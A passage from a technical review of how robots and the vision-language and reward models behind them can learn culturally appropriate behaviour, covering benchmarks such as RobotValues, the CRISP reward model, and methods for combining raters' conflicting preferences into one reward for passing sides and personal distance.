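Language models wrote nearly all of the benchmark. Each scene starts from the country, age, health, job and household of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. One respondent is a 53-year-old married woman in a Libyan city who works part-time. A language model invents a scene in such a person's home and 17 possible actions, then writes how each person affected might react to each action. A model then uses these reactions to identify which value each action puts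 first. An image generator draws the scene from the robot's viewpoint. Automatic checks and one researcher's final check of every picture removed 46% of the scenes.

For the automatic checks, Han and colleagues first had a language model give ratings on a 5-point scale. It gave a 4 or a 5 more than 85% of the time, so they switched to yes-or-no questions. A rating of 4 out of 5 for how a robot passes someone in a corridor could be just as uninformative.

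They gave the finished scenes to ten VLMs that roboticists use, most of them small, and asked for the most appropriate action. Each model saw each scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time. The researchers sorted the actions into Li and colleagues' ten household norms and counted the chosen action as a win over each of the others. Bradley–Terry scores from these wins were high for safety, accommodation and consideration, and low for privacy and security.

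Safety actions are more common in the benchmark than privacy actions (27% against 8%), but this does not explain the result. If a model picks at random from a scene with two safety actions and one privacy action, it picks safety twice as often. But each safety pick counts as one win over privacy, while each privacy pick counts as two wins over safety, so the two norms win equally often on average.

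The scores don't show that the models undervalue privacy, because Han and colleagues did not ask people to make the same choices. Most people might also put safety first when there is water on the floor.

### When the instruction conflicts with the default

Han and colleagues then told the models which value to prioritise. The table shows how often five of the models chose an action that matched that value. For the last column, the instructions described the value in detail (for example, "gentle deference to support elderly independence") instead of naming a broad norm.

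| Model | Instruction matches default | Instruction conflicts with default | Conflicts, value described in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 79.7% | 24.6% | 31.2% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 77.8% | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B | 71.8% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% | – |

The ten models were 65–80% accurate when the instruction matched the default and 13–25% accurate when it conflicted. Six did worse than random choice in the conflicting cases.

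Scores near 20% do not mean that the instruction had no effect. A model that ignored it and always repeated its default choice would score 100% in the matching cases and 0% in the conflicting ones. Suppose instead that Qwen3-VL 2B repeated its default choice 66% of the time and otherwise picked at random. This would give about the right score in the matching cases:

0.66 + 0.34 × 0.35 ≈ 0.78

But it would then score only 0.34 × 0.20, or about 7%, in the conflicting cases. It actually scored 18.5%, so the instruction probably changed some choices, though far too few for an engineer to rely on.

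Han and colleagues tested whether the models make these errors because they don't know which action serves which value. They asked the models to name the value behind each action. Even when a model named it correctly, its accuracy in the conflicting cases was only 16–29%. Detailed descriptions helped all ten models, which suggests that an instruction such as "stay at least 1.2 metres away" may work better than "be considerate".

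Training helped much more than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL 2B on 70% of the scenes, giving it the requested value and the correct action. On scenes it had not seen, its accuracy rose from 32% to 78%, and in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. So even a small model can learn to follow an instruction that goes against its default. But on a separate text test, where the model had to pick the response that matched a given value, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 54%. Much of what it learned may therefore be specific to the way RobotValues labels actions.

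The scenes draw on survey respondents from 64 countries, but RobotValues does not measure what people in those countries want. The Libyan woman's age and job came from the survey, for example, but a language model generated her opinion of the robot. A VLM that scored 100% would therefore match language models' predictions of what Libyans would say.

### Prompts that name no norm

RobotValues covers choices such as whether to clean or to comfort, while Xiao and Yamasaki studied movement among pedestrians. They tested ten system prompts, the general instructions a model receives before each question. Their basic prompt asks for "safe, smooth, and socially appropriate paths". The other nine add an instruction to compete against humans, other AI systems or the model's past self, and some also ask the model to explain its reasoning or describe what it perceives. None of the prompts names a country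 or states a rule such as keeping right.

Without a system prompt, GPT-4o chose the recorded action in 33 of 60 test images from SNEI. It did so in 30 with the basic prompt and in 38 when told to explain its reasoning and compete against humans. On MUSON, a similar dataset, the same prompt raised its score from 85 to 90 out of 160. With ten prompts to choose from, the best one could easily have gained five images on each test by luck.

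System prompts can also lower accuracy. For two of the small VLMs that Xiao and Yamasaki trained on SNEI, nine of the ten prompts did worse than no system prompt, in the worst case reducing accuracy from 45% to 27%. Anyone who sees scores change after adding a country's name to a prompt should therefore check how much they change after adding an irrelevant sentence instead.

### Changing only the country

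*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a country's name by giving five language models 14 scenarios, each in one version that named the country and one that didn't. In one scenario, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company wants men and women to sit together, but a venue employee privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them.

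The models wrote a formal description of each situation for a planning program, rather than scoring behaviour. Each description listed who was involved, what each person or robot could do and what could happen next. When Saudi Arabia was named in the seating scenario, one model's description had five possible endings and another's had two. Across the 14 scenarios, naming the country made the descriptions written by four of the five models less similar to a reference, by up to 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results of an automatic check for the expected elements hardly changed.

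The largest change came from Qwen 3.8 27B, and it could be chance. Djaffal and colleagues generated only one description for each model, scenario and version. In another part of the study, they gave the models identical prompts three times, and Qwen's scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.36. If its scores varied as much here, the standard error of the average change over 14 scenarios would be:

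0.36 × √(2/14) ≈ 0.14

This is about as large as the change itself, though the comparison is rough because the two parts of the study calculate similarity differently. Djaffal and colleagues say they have not established bias, which would require people to judge whether the changes were justified.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, ran a larger test. They asked four language models from 2024 and 2025 whom a robot should help first in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, for example a distressed child or a distressed grandparent. They used data from the Moral Machine survey to predict how the answers should differ between countries. If Mexicans favour the young more strongly than Japanese people do, a model that adjusts well to each country should choose the child more often in Mexico.

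The researchers compared every pair of countries in 144 test conditions, which gave 864 pairs. A pair is concordant if the model's choices differ in the same direction as the survey data, and discordant if they differ in the opposite direction. Kendall's τ summarises the result:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A τ of 1 would mean the model always had the order right. Over 57,600 decisions, τ was 0.086, so out of 864 pairs, the model put only about 74 more in the right order than in the wrong order. When the choice was between helping many people and helping few, GPT-4o often gave identical results for all four countries.

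Telling the models which country the robot was in and that it mainly served local citizens did not reliably help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made things worse. Prompts helped consistently only when they described the local tendency, for instance that people there often put the many first but sometimes the few, and those prompts supplied the knowledge that the models were supposed to have. The researchers also used Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and so on, so the test can't separate the effect of country from that of language. Answers to the Moral Machine, which were about whom a car should spare in a fatal crash, may be a poor guide to whom a robot should comfort.

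Neither study asked a model to score movement. An engineer could do this with the mirrored clips described earlier, by adding "This corridor is in Bonn" or "This corridor is in Osaka" to the prompt. Suppose a VLM scores passing on the right 0.6 points higher than passing on the left when the prompt names no city, 0.7 points higher for Bonn and 0.4 points higher for Osaka. Naming the city moves the scores towards the local norm, but a robot trained on the Osaka scores would still learn to keep right. Stating in the prompt which side to take would address this more directly, provided the VLM follows the rule.

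### Training a reward model on norms from 19 cultures

An engineer can't write a rule for every situation, so some researchers train the reward model on many norms at once. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, did this for text. Their reward model, CRISP-RM, scores written advice on what someone should do in a social situation. They built it in five steps:

1. They collected 1,636 norms: 734 from *CulturalBench*, 725 from *NormAd* and 177 from FORK, a set of questions about food customs. For *CulturalBench* and FORK, a language model turned each question and its correct answer into a rule.
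2. Language models invented up to three settings for each norm and wrote a scenario for each setting that hinted at the norm without stating it. In one scenario, someone receives a farewell gift at a German workplace. Copies of GPT-5.5 then tried to answer the questions, compared the answers with the norm, and revised or rejected faulty scenarios. This left 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, including 3,521 for training.
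3. Ten language models answered the scenarios, and the researchers generated extra answers of deliberately varied quality. GPT-5.6 Sol received the norm and scored each answer from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (fully appropriate).
4. A program paired answers to the same scenario and marked the one with the higher score as preferred. It dropped ties and kept at most eight pairs per scenario.
5. Yuan and colleagues trained two small language models to give the preferred answer a higher reward, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as *RL-VLM-F*. These reward models receive the culture, the scenario, the question and the answer, but not the norm.

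Turning scores into pairs discards the size of the difference between them, so a 5 against a 4 counts the same as a 5 against a 1. A serious insult and a small slip therefore have the same weight in training.

The researchers tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 answers and then grading its picks on two benchmarks. NormCompass consists of 222 of the researchers' own scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol again graded the answers from 1 to 5. *CultureForest* (2026), a separate benchmark, scores free-text answers from −100 to 100.

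| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-RM | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| CRISP-RM | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| QRM Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| Skywork Reward V2 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |

CRISP-RM beat general reward models many times its size, though its lead over the largest one on NormCompass was only 0.09 points. In *CultureForest*, all seven general reward models that Yuan and colleagues tested picked worse answers than random choice did.

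### From slightly wrong to very wrong

Yuan and colleagues also used the rewards to train three language models, with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The language model writes eight answers to a scenario, and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is:

A = (its reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The table compares CRISP-RM with Skywork Reward V2, a general reward model of the same size.

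| Language model | NormCompass: before | With Skywork | With CRISP-RM | CultureForest: before | With Skywork | With CRISP-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 60.1 | 29.4 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 2.29 | 2.77 | 3.02 | 39.9 | 31.9 | 51.8 |

With CRISP-RM, scores rose or stayed the same on both benchmarks. With Skywork, the two Qwen models lost more than 30 points on *CultureForest*, although one of them improved on NormCompass. Excluding answers in an invalid format left the losses nearly as large or made them larger, so formatting errors were not the cause.

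*CultureForest* uses a small model to judge whether an answer satisfies each norm, violates it or is neutral. On the final scale, satisfying a strict norm is worth 100 points, being neutral −50 and violating it −100. A loss of 32 points could therefore mean that 16% of these judgments went from satisfied to violated, or that 21% went from satisfied to neutral because the answers became vaguer. A robot trained with such a reward might become rude in the first case and only unhelpful in the second.

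In the German scenario, the norm is to open a gift on receiving it. CRISP-RM preferred the answer that recommended opening it in front of the group. General reward models preferred an answer that was polite but broke the norm, which recommended thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private.

Giving the reward model the correct norm does not necessarily prevent this. Yuan and colleagues also tried CuSiR, a reward that adds up separate scores for culture, social behaviour and politeness. The culture score had access to the correct norm, yet all three language models lost between 19 and 34 points on *CultureForest*.

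These results also show that a reward model can look almost harmless until someone trains another model with it. When Skywork picked the best of 16 existing answers, the *CultureForest* score was only 1.6 points below random choice. Training with Skywork for 880 steps lowered Qwen3 4B's score by 32 points, because training can produce kinds of answer absent from the original 16. An engineer who checks a VLM by having it rank 16 recorded robot runs could miss a fault that becomes serious during training.

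### Reacting to a label instead of the behaviour

A reward model may also respond to the mention of a culture without judging whether the behaviour suits that culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested this with 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. In one version of each answer, they replaced the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name. In others, they removed the name, switched to another language or rephrased the text. Only replacing the fact should change the score much. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact was replaced, but weaker models' scores changed more with the name, language or wording.

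Think-as-Locals trains a reward model to write down criteria for a good answer in the relevant culture before it compares two answers. The model receives a reward of +1 for choosing the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. It receives an additional reward if its written criteria make the correct verdict more probable than it would be without them.

On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, Think-as-Locals raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62.6% to 78.8%. Much of this gain probably came from the training data, because a rival method trained on the same data reached 75.5%. As with Describe and Assess, an engineer can also read the criteria and notice, for example, that the model has assumed everyone in Osaka wants robots to keep their distance.

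### Where the rules come from

GPT-5.6 Sol scored CRISP-RM's training answers and also graded its results on NormCompass, its main test, so part of the improvement there could reflect a closer match to GPT-5.6 Sol's scoring. To check the grader, Yuan and colleagues had two people score 100 answers. The correlation was 0.71 between the two people and 0.75 between people and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, but as with *NormAd*, the people only checked answers against a norm they were given, so their agreement does not show that the norm is correct.

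*CultureForest* is a better test because it uses a different grader, but it is not fully independent. Its norms come from the Cultural Atlas, as do those in *NormAd*, which supplied 44% of CRISP-RM's norms and all the norms behind the NormCompass scenarios. Zhang and colleagues also took some of their benchmark's questions from the Atlas. If the Atlas is wrong or out of date about a country, a reward model could learn the mistake and be marked correct for it on all three benchmarks.

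Most of these norms are also single rules for a whole country, so they share *NormAd*'s problem with people who depart from the dominant custom. *CultureForest* partly allows for this by giving half weight to norms that people may sometimes break, such as eating with chopsticks in China. Yuan and colleagues cite SCPO, a method meant to balance the preferences of different communities within a culture, and they warn against using their own data or reward models to make assumptions about individuals.

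A single rule per country may be good enough for deciding which side to pass people on, but not for personal distance, which varies much more among individuals.

### What physical behaviour would require

CRISP-RM learned from pairs of written answers, such as opening a gift now or later. In the corridor, both behaviours in a pair might be described as "pass the pedestrian", and the difference that matters might be 30 centimetres or half a second. Yerukola and colleagues' training set is closer to the corridor case because it consists of pictures, but it contains no video.

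A version for movement would need pairs of clips of the same encounter that differ in one respect, such as the gap, the speed or the side, and people from the place where the robot will work to choose between them. If an engineer collected as many pairs as CRISP-RM's limit allows (3,521 × 8 = 28,168) and paid three local people $0.40 each per pair, the judgments would cost about $34,000. Simulation could supply the clips cheaply, but the engineer would have to repeat some of the encounters with a real robot, since people may judge distance differently on a screen.

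The VLM would also have to perceive the difference, and the training method makes this more important. Suppose a robot tries eight passes in simulation, four on each side, and the VLM gives every pass the same reward. All the advantages are then zero, and the robot learns nothing about which side to take. Now suppose that the VLM has a slight preference for the right:

| Reward for right-hand passes | Reward for left-hand passes | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
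|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.94 | −0.94 |

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a score difference of 0.01 pushes the robot toward passing on the right as strongly as a difference of 0.80. A preference too small for an engineer to notice could therefore decide which side the robot takes. Other differences between the passes, such as their speed, would normally weaken this effect. Even so, a reward model for movement should give nearly equal rewards to passes that local people consider equally good.

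Finally, accuracy on held-out clips would not be enough, given how badly Skywork's small errors grew during training. The engineer would have to train a policy with the reward, stop at several points, and have new people from the same place walk past the robot each time and rate it. If the ratings fell while the reward kept rising, the robot would be learning behaviour that the VLM scores higher but pedestrians rate lower.

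## Combining conflicting judgments into one reward

People from the same place sometimes disagree about which of two passes is better, but the robot still needs one reward for each pass. Most methods pool everyone's answers. The resulting behaviour may suit everyone, only the majority, or nobody, depending on the norm and on what the engineer pools.

### What pooling does to disagreement

Averaging positions has the same flaw as imitating the average of drivers who pass on different sides. If half of the raters want the robot to pass 1 metre to the left of someone standing in a wide corridor and half want 1 metre to the right, the average, counting left as negative, sends it straight at the person:

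(−1 + 1) / 2 = 0

Averaging scores works better. If half the raters prefer each side, and each rater gives 5 to the preferred side, 3 to the other and 1 to the middle, both sides average 4 and the middle averages 1. The robot then avoids the pedestrian, but the tie doesn't settle which side it should take.

Averaging distances causes a different problem. Suppose half of the people in the building need a gap of 0.8 metres and half need 1.2. The mean of 1.0 metre is too close for half of them and 20 centimetres more than the others need. The first error is worse, because too small a gap upsets someone, while too large a gap only lengthens the robot's path. A gap of 1.2 metres would suit everyone in a wide corridor. A corridor 1.75 metres wide, like the one in the Bordeaux experiment, would be too narrow for that gap, so the robot would have to wait elsewhere.

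Training can also turn a modest majority into near-total control. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a quick, close pass and 40 prefer a slow, wide one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the quick pass a lead of:

r_quick − r_wide = ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the goal as maximising the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. The best policy under this goal gives each behaviour a probability proportional to:

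(starting probability) × exp(r/β)

If the robot starts with equal odds and β is 0.1, the odds of a quick pass become exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the robot follows the majority about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would do so 60% of the time. An engineer may choose β only to keep training stable, but the choice also determines how often the robot acts as the minority prefers.

The reward model can predict the minority's preferences poorly even before this happens. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate two groups of users who wanted different things from a chatbot, then trained one reward model on both groups' choices. The model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size, 49% when the first group was twice as large, which is no better than chance, and 42% when it was ten times as large. They also proved that a group's minimum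 loss from a pooled reward grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Each simulated user wanted a different task done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. With two users, a pooled reward predicted exactly 50% of their choices, and the trained arm did what the user wanted 27% of the time. With four users, the arm never did what the user wanted.

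### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces these problems to hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the criterion the rater had in mind.

They proved that the Bradley–Terry method, given unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, ranks options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

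B(a) = average, over the other options b, of P(a preferred to b)

Under this rule, an option that nobody ranks first can change which option wins. Suppose 60 raters rank the quick pass first, the wide pass second and waiting third. The other 40 rank the wide pass first, waiting second and the quick pass third.

| Options in the dataset | Quick pass | Wide pass | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and wide only | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
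| All three | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| All three, after the 60 misreport | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When the clips show only the quick pass and the wide pass, the quick pass gets the higher fitted reward. Adding clips of a waiting robot puts the wide pass ahead by about 0.31, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer the quick pass. With β at 0.1, the robot would then choose the wide pass about 95% of the time. An engineer can therefore change how the robot behaves just by choosing which clips to show.

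In the last row, the 60 falsely rank the wide pass below waiting, and their favourite wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. Hospital staff who have to live with the robot might do this, though paid strangers have little reason to.

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This seriously harms poorer students for a small gain to the majority. In the corridor, a patient's fear of close passes would count the same as a nurse's wish to save two seconds.

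Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters have different preferences, no method can always recover the average benefit of each option from their comparisons alone, however many there are. Pooling is safer when raters disagree only because of random error. If the errors follow the same pattern for every option, the pooled ranking will normally match the ranking by average benefit.

The main alternatives to pooling need different data.

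| Method | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a place or person | r(behaviour, place or person) | Each rater's location or identity |
| Distribution of rewards | mean μ and spread σ for each behaviour | Many overlapping comparisons |
| Chosen panel | median, over sampled panels, of the mean score | Each rater's identity and traits |
| Worst-off group | maximise the lowest group's average reward | Group labels, or identities from which to infer groups |
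| Coverage limit | smallest distance that satisfies a share *q* of people | A measured distance for each person |

### A separate reward for each place

In Yuan and colleagues' CRISP-RM, the reward depends on place because the model receives the name of the culture along with the text. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate reward model for each community. Its method, SCPO, is meant to capture a community's distinctive preferences without letting extreme ones dominate. In the paper's experiments, each community is a whole country.

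SCPO starts with a general reward model and a set of choices that people in one country made between chatbot answers. It first removes most of the choices that the general model would also have made. It then gives each remaining choice a weight:

W = min(exp((r_preferred − r_rejected)/β), 1)

Here, the rewards come from the general model. With β set to 1, the weight is 0.90 if that model scores the country's preferred answer 0.1 points below the other, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points below. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a real cultural difference, while a strong one may be an error or an extreme view.

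SCPO was tested on the PRISM conversations for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. The table shows the average share of choices that each version of a small reward model predicted correctly.

| Version | All of the country's choices | Choices on which the country and the general model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Trained on all the country's choices | 62.1% | 27.4% |
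| Trained after filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| SCPO | 63.4% | 28.7% |

SCPO beats ordinary training by only 1.3 percentage points, and with a larger reward model, its best version led by less than 0.2 points. On an opinion survey, SCPO raised the match to people's answers from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, but Oh and colleagues report this result only for four countries where SCPO had already done well.

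The last column matters more for contested norms. When a country disagreed with the general model, SCPO matched the country's judgment less than 30% of the time. Oh and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because a very high figure could mean that the model had learned extreme opinions. For passing sides, however, such a low figure would be a failure. If a general model strongly favours passing on the right, every choice of the left by people in Osaka will look extreme and receive a low weight.

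The training data were also entirely in English, which excludes many people in Chile, Mexico and Israel. Oh and colleagues warn that treating a country as one community can hide the views of minorities within it.

### A separate reward for each person

Fitting a reward to each individual avoids that problem but requires answers from everyone. Kalra and colleagues reduce the number needed. Their method, P3L, turns each recorded movement into a vector φ and finds the main directions **w**₁, **w**₂ and so on in which preferred movements differ from rejected ones. A new user answers some comparisons, and the program gives more weight *k* to the directions that explain the answers best:

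r(movement) = Σ kᵢ (**w**ᵢ · φ(movement))

In the kitchen with four possible tasks, this raised the success rate from 0% to 66% when the training data identified the raters. With anonymous data, the trained arm succeeded only 5% of the time, even though the reward still predicted 72% of users' choices. Real users would be harder to satisfy than these simulated ones, who each wanted exactly one thing.

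Grouping similar users is a compromise between one reward for everyone and a separate reward for each person. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users who differed in how much they valued qualities such as stability and speed in a walking robot. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short movements good or bad. The program assigned users to groups, fitted a reward to each group, and repeated both steps.

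Kim and colleagues compared methods by users' average satisfaction, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. Two users at 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. When the labels contained no errors, three or five group rewards beat both one pooled reward and 30 individual ones on all three measures. The individual rewards did badly because each had so few labels. A company would also find it easier to test three policies than 30 before selling a robot.

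Some users still did poorly. In one of the four simulations, satisfaction averaged 0.47 overall but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30%. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real people, but *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) found that grouping real raters improved rewards for text summaries. *PrefMoE* (2026) also combines several reward models, to make a robot's reward more reliable when raters give conflicting labels to the same pair of movements.

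A person can also correct the robot directly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on a laptop. A language model then edits the list of features the reward measures, adding distance from the laptop and from other electronics and removing anything irrelevant. This suits a robot with one owner, but it would not protect a guest who dislikes the robot passing close by unless the guest could correct it too.

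### Predicting how much people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own solution works without knowing who the raters are. Instead of one reward, their model gives each option a mean μ and a spread σ, and training reduces this loss whenever a rater prefers a to b:

loss = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the fraction into a probability. The spreads show which options divide people. An overall measure, r², gives the share of variation that the options themselves explain:

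r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

One test used chatbot answers that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model's r² was 0.89 and 0.77 when the two kinds of judgment were kept separate, but 0.53 when they were mixed. The lower r² revealed the conflict even though no one had labelled it.

An engineer can then choose options by a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose the quick pass has a mean of 3.2 and a spread of 1.0, and the wide pass has a mean of 3.0 and a spread of 0.3. The quick pass has the higher mean, but at the 10th percentile (μ − 1.28σ) the wide pass scores higher, with 2.62 against 1.92. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, one version of their model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 13% of test cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. It judged helpfulness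 correctly 66% of the time, almost as often as the ordinary model (68%).

If half of the raters want the robot to pass on the left and half on the right, both sides have a large spread, and a robot that avoids controversy may stand still. The method also counts careless answers as disagreement. Estimating the spreads takes comparisons among many options, because if raters compare only two and split 60 to 40, a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits the data as well as a difference of 1 with a combined spread of 4.

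### Choosing the panel

With jury learning, the engineer decides openly whose opinions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning* to detect abusive online comments. The engineer sets the make-up of a panel, such as six women and six men. A model that has learned how each rater tends to score comments predicts every member's score for a new one, and the program averages the predictions. It repeats this with many randomly drawn panels of the same make-up and takes the median of their averages.

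Suppose wheelchair users rate a robot's pass at 60 centimetres a 2 and everyone else rates it a 4. If 5% of the raters use wheelchairs, the ordinary average is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 3.9. If half of the panel's seats are reserved for wheelchair users, the average is 3.0.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design panels of raters. The panels had 2.9 times as many non-White members as panels drawn from the original dataset would have had, and using them changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model that predicted each rater's score was off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same score for every rater.

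Their data came from 17,280 raters, each of whom had scored at least 20 comments and answered questions about themselves. Robotics has no similar dataset, and only four people labelled the SNEI images, too few for one panel of 12. Taking the median protects against errors in predicting a few members, but not against errors that affect most of them. If the model can't detect how close the robot came, it will mispredict every member's judgment. A minority on a panel can still be outvoted, so the method shows whose judgments are counted but doesn't ensure that the choice is fair.

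### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose choosing the policy that is best for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise, over policies, the minimum over groups of (average reward for the group)

If nobody has labelled the groups, their program infers them from each rater's choices, much as Kim and colleagues' program does. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

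In one test with two simulated groups, GPT-4 preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to the original's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. With a pooled reward from equally large groups, the figures were 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing several rewards can make training unstable and that training them all is expensive.

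Bradley–Terry rewards also cause difficulty because they have no natural zero. Suppose staff have rewards of 2 for the quick pass and 1 for the wide one, while patients have 11 and 12. Under the rule, staff are worst off whichever pass the robot makes, so it always passes quickly. Subtracting 10 from both of the patients' rewards changes none of their predicted choices, but now the best policy is to toss a coin. An engineer has to put the groups on a common scale first, which can't be done from comparisons alone.

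The rule also doesn't account for the size of groups, so a few people who want a robot to stay 3 metres away could keep it out of a hospital corridor.

### A limit that covers most people

For distance, an engineer can avoid averaging by choosing what share of people the robot should satisfy. Gao and colleagues did this with CALM, using the experiment described earlier in which 41 seated people stopped an approaching humanoid robot. It started 3.5 metres away and walked at 0.4 metres per second. Each person went through eight approaches, with four arm postures in each of two rooms. If F(d) is the share of people who let the robot come to distance *d* or closer, the limit for a share *q* is:

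d_q = F⁻¹(q)

The table compares the average stopping distances with the limit for 80% of people, in centimetres.

| How far the arms reached forward | Average, small room | Average, large room | Limit for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 66 | 88 |
| 25 | 68 | 76 | 118 |
| 35 | 76 | 79 | 126 |
| 45 | 98 | 98 | 147 |

The 80% limits are 22 to 50 centimetres larger than the averages, so a robot that relied on averages would come too close for many people. Ignoring posture would cause the same problem. If the robot applied the arms-down limit of 88 centimetres with its arms fully extended and approached to 1.10 metres, the model predicts that 36% of people would stop it.

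Gao and colleagues also calculated how many of 17 target distances the robot could reach while respecting the limits. It could reach three with its arms extended throughout, and ten if it could change posture on the way. Nobody has tested how people react when a robot lowers its arms in front of them.

People stopped the robot at similar distances in both rooms, but 36 of the 41 felt more constrained by its closeness in the small one, so stopping distance does not capture all discomfort. The participants' average age was 25, so the limits may not suit a care home. Distances were measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. Extending the robot's arms by 45 centimetres increased the average stopping distance by only 31 to 36 centimetres, so the extra reach alone could account for the increase.

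Even an accurate 80% limit leaves out one person in five. If the robot goes up to the limit with ten people in a row, the chance that at least one will stop it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The people left out may also belong to the same group. If 10% of residents use wheelchairs and all of them need more room than the limit allows, the robot could satisfy 80% of residents but no wheelchair users. Calculating a separate limit for each group would reveal this.

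### Matching the method to the norm

Assuming that the engineer has decided to follow local practice, passing sides need one answer for each place. Suppose 90% of pedestrians in a building keep right, and an encounter goes smoothly when the robot and the pedestrian follow the same rule. A robot that always keeps right has a smooth encounter 90% of the time. If it copies the population and keeps right in only 90% of encounters, the figure is:

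0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A robot that chooses its passing side by tossing a coin, as the worst-off rule might recommend, would pick the side a person expects only 50% of the time. Training tends to follow the majority nearly every time, which is unfair to a minority on distance but useful for choosing a side. Adapting the side to each person would help little, because a stranger walking towards the robot can't know what it has learned about them. The reward should depend on the place, since people mostly keep left in the Osaka passage and right in Bonn.

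A robot can keep a different distance from each person, such as 0.8 metres from one and 1.2 from the next, without confusing either. It could start with a minimum distance that suits most local people, then leave more room for someone who steps back or asks for it. Other personal matters, such as whether a household robot should be tactful or blunt with its owner, can also vary by person.

An engineer could keep the two norms apart in the reward:

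R = R_task − a·s − b·max(0, D − d)

Here, *s* is 1 if the robot passes on the wrong side for that place and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the gap in metres. D is the distance this person needs, or the local limit if that distance is unknown. One person's wish for less room cannot offset another person's need for more. With *b* at 5 and D at 1.2, a gap of 1.0 metre lowers the reward by one point, while gaps of 1.2 and 1.5 metres do not lower it.

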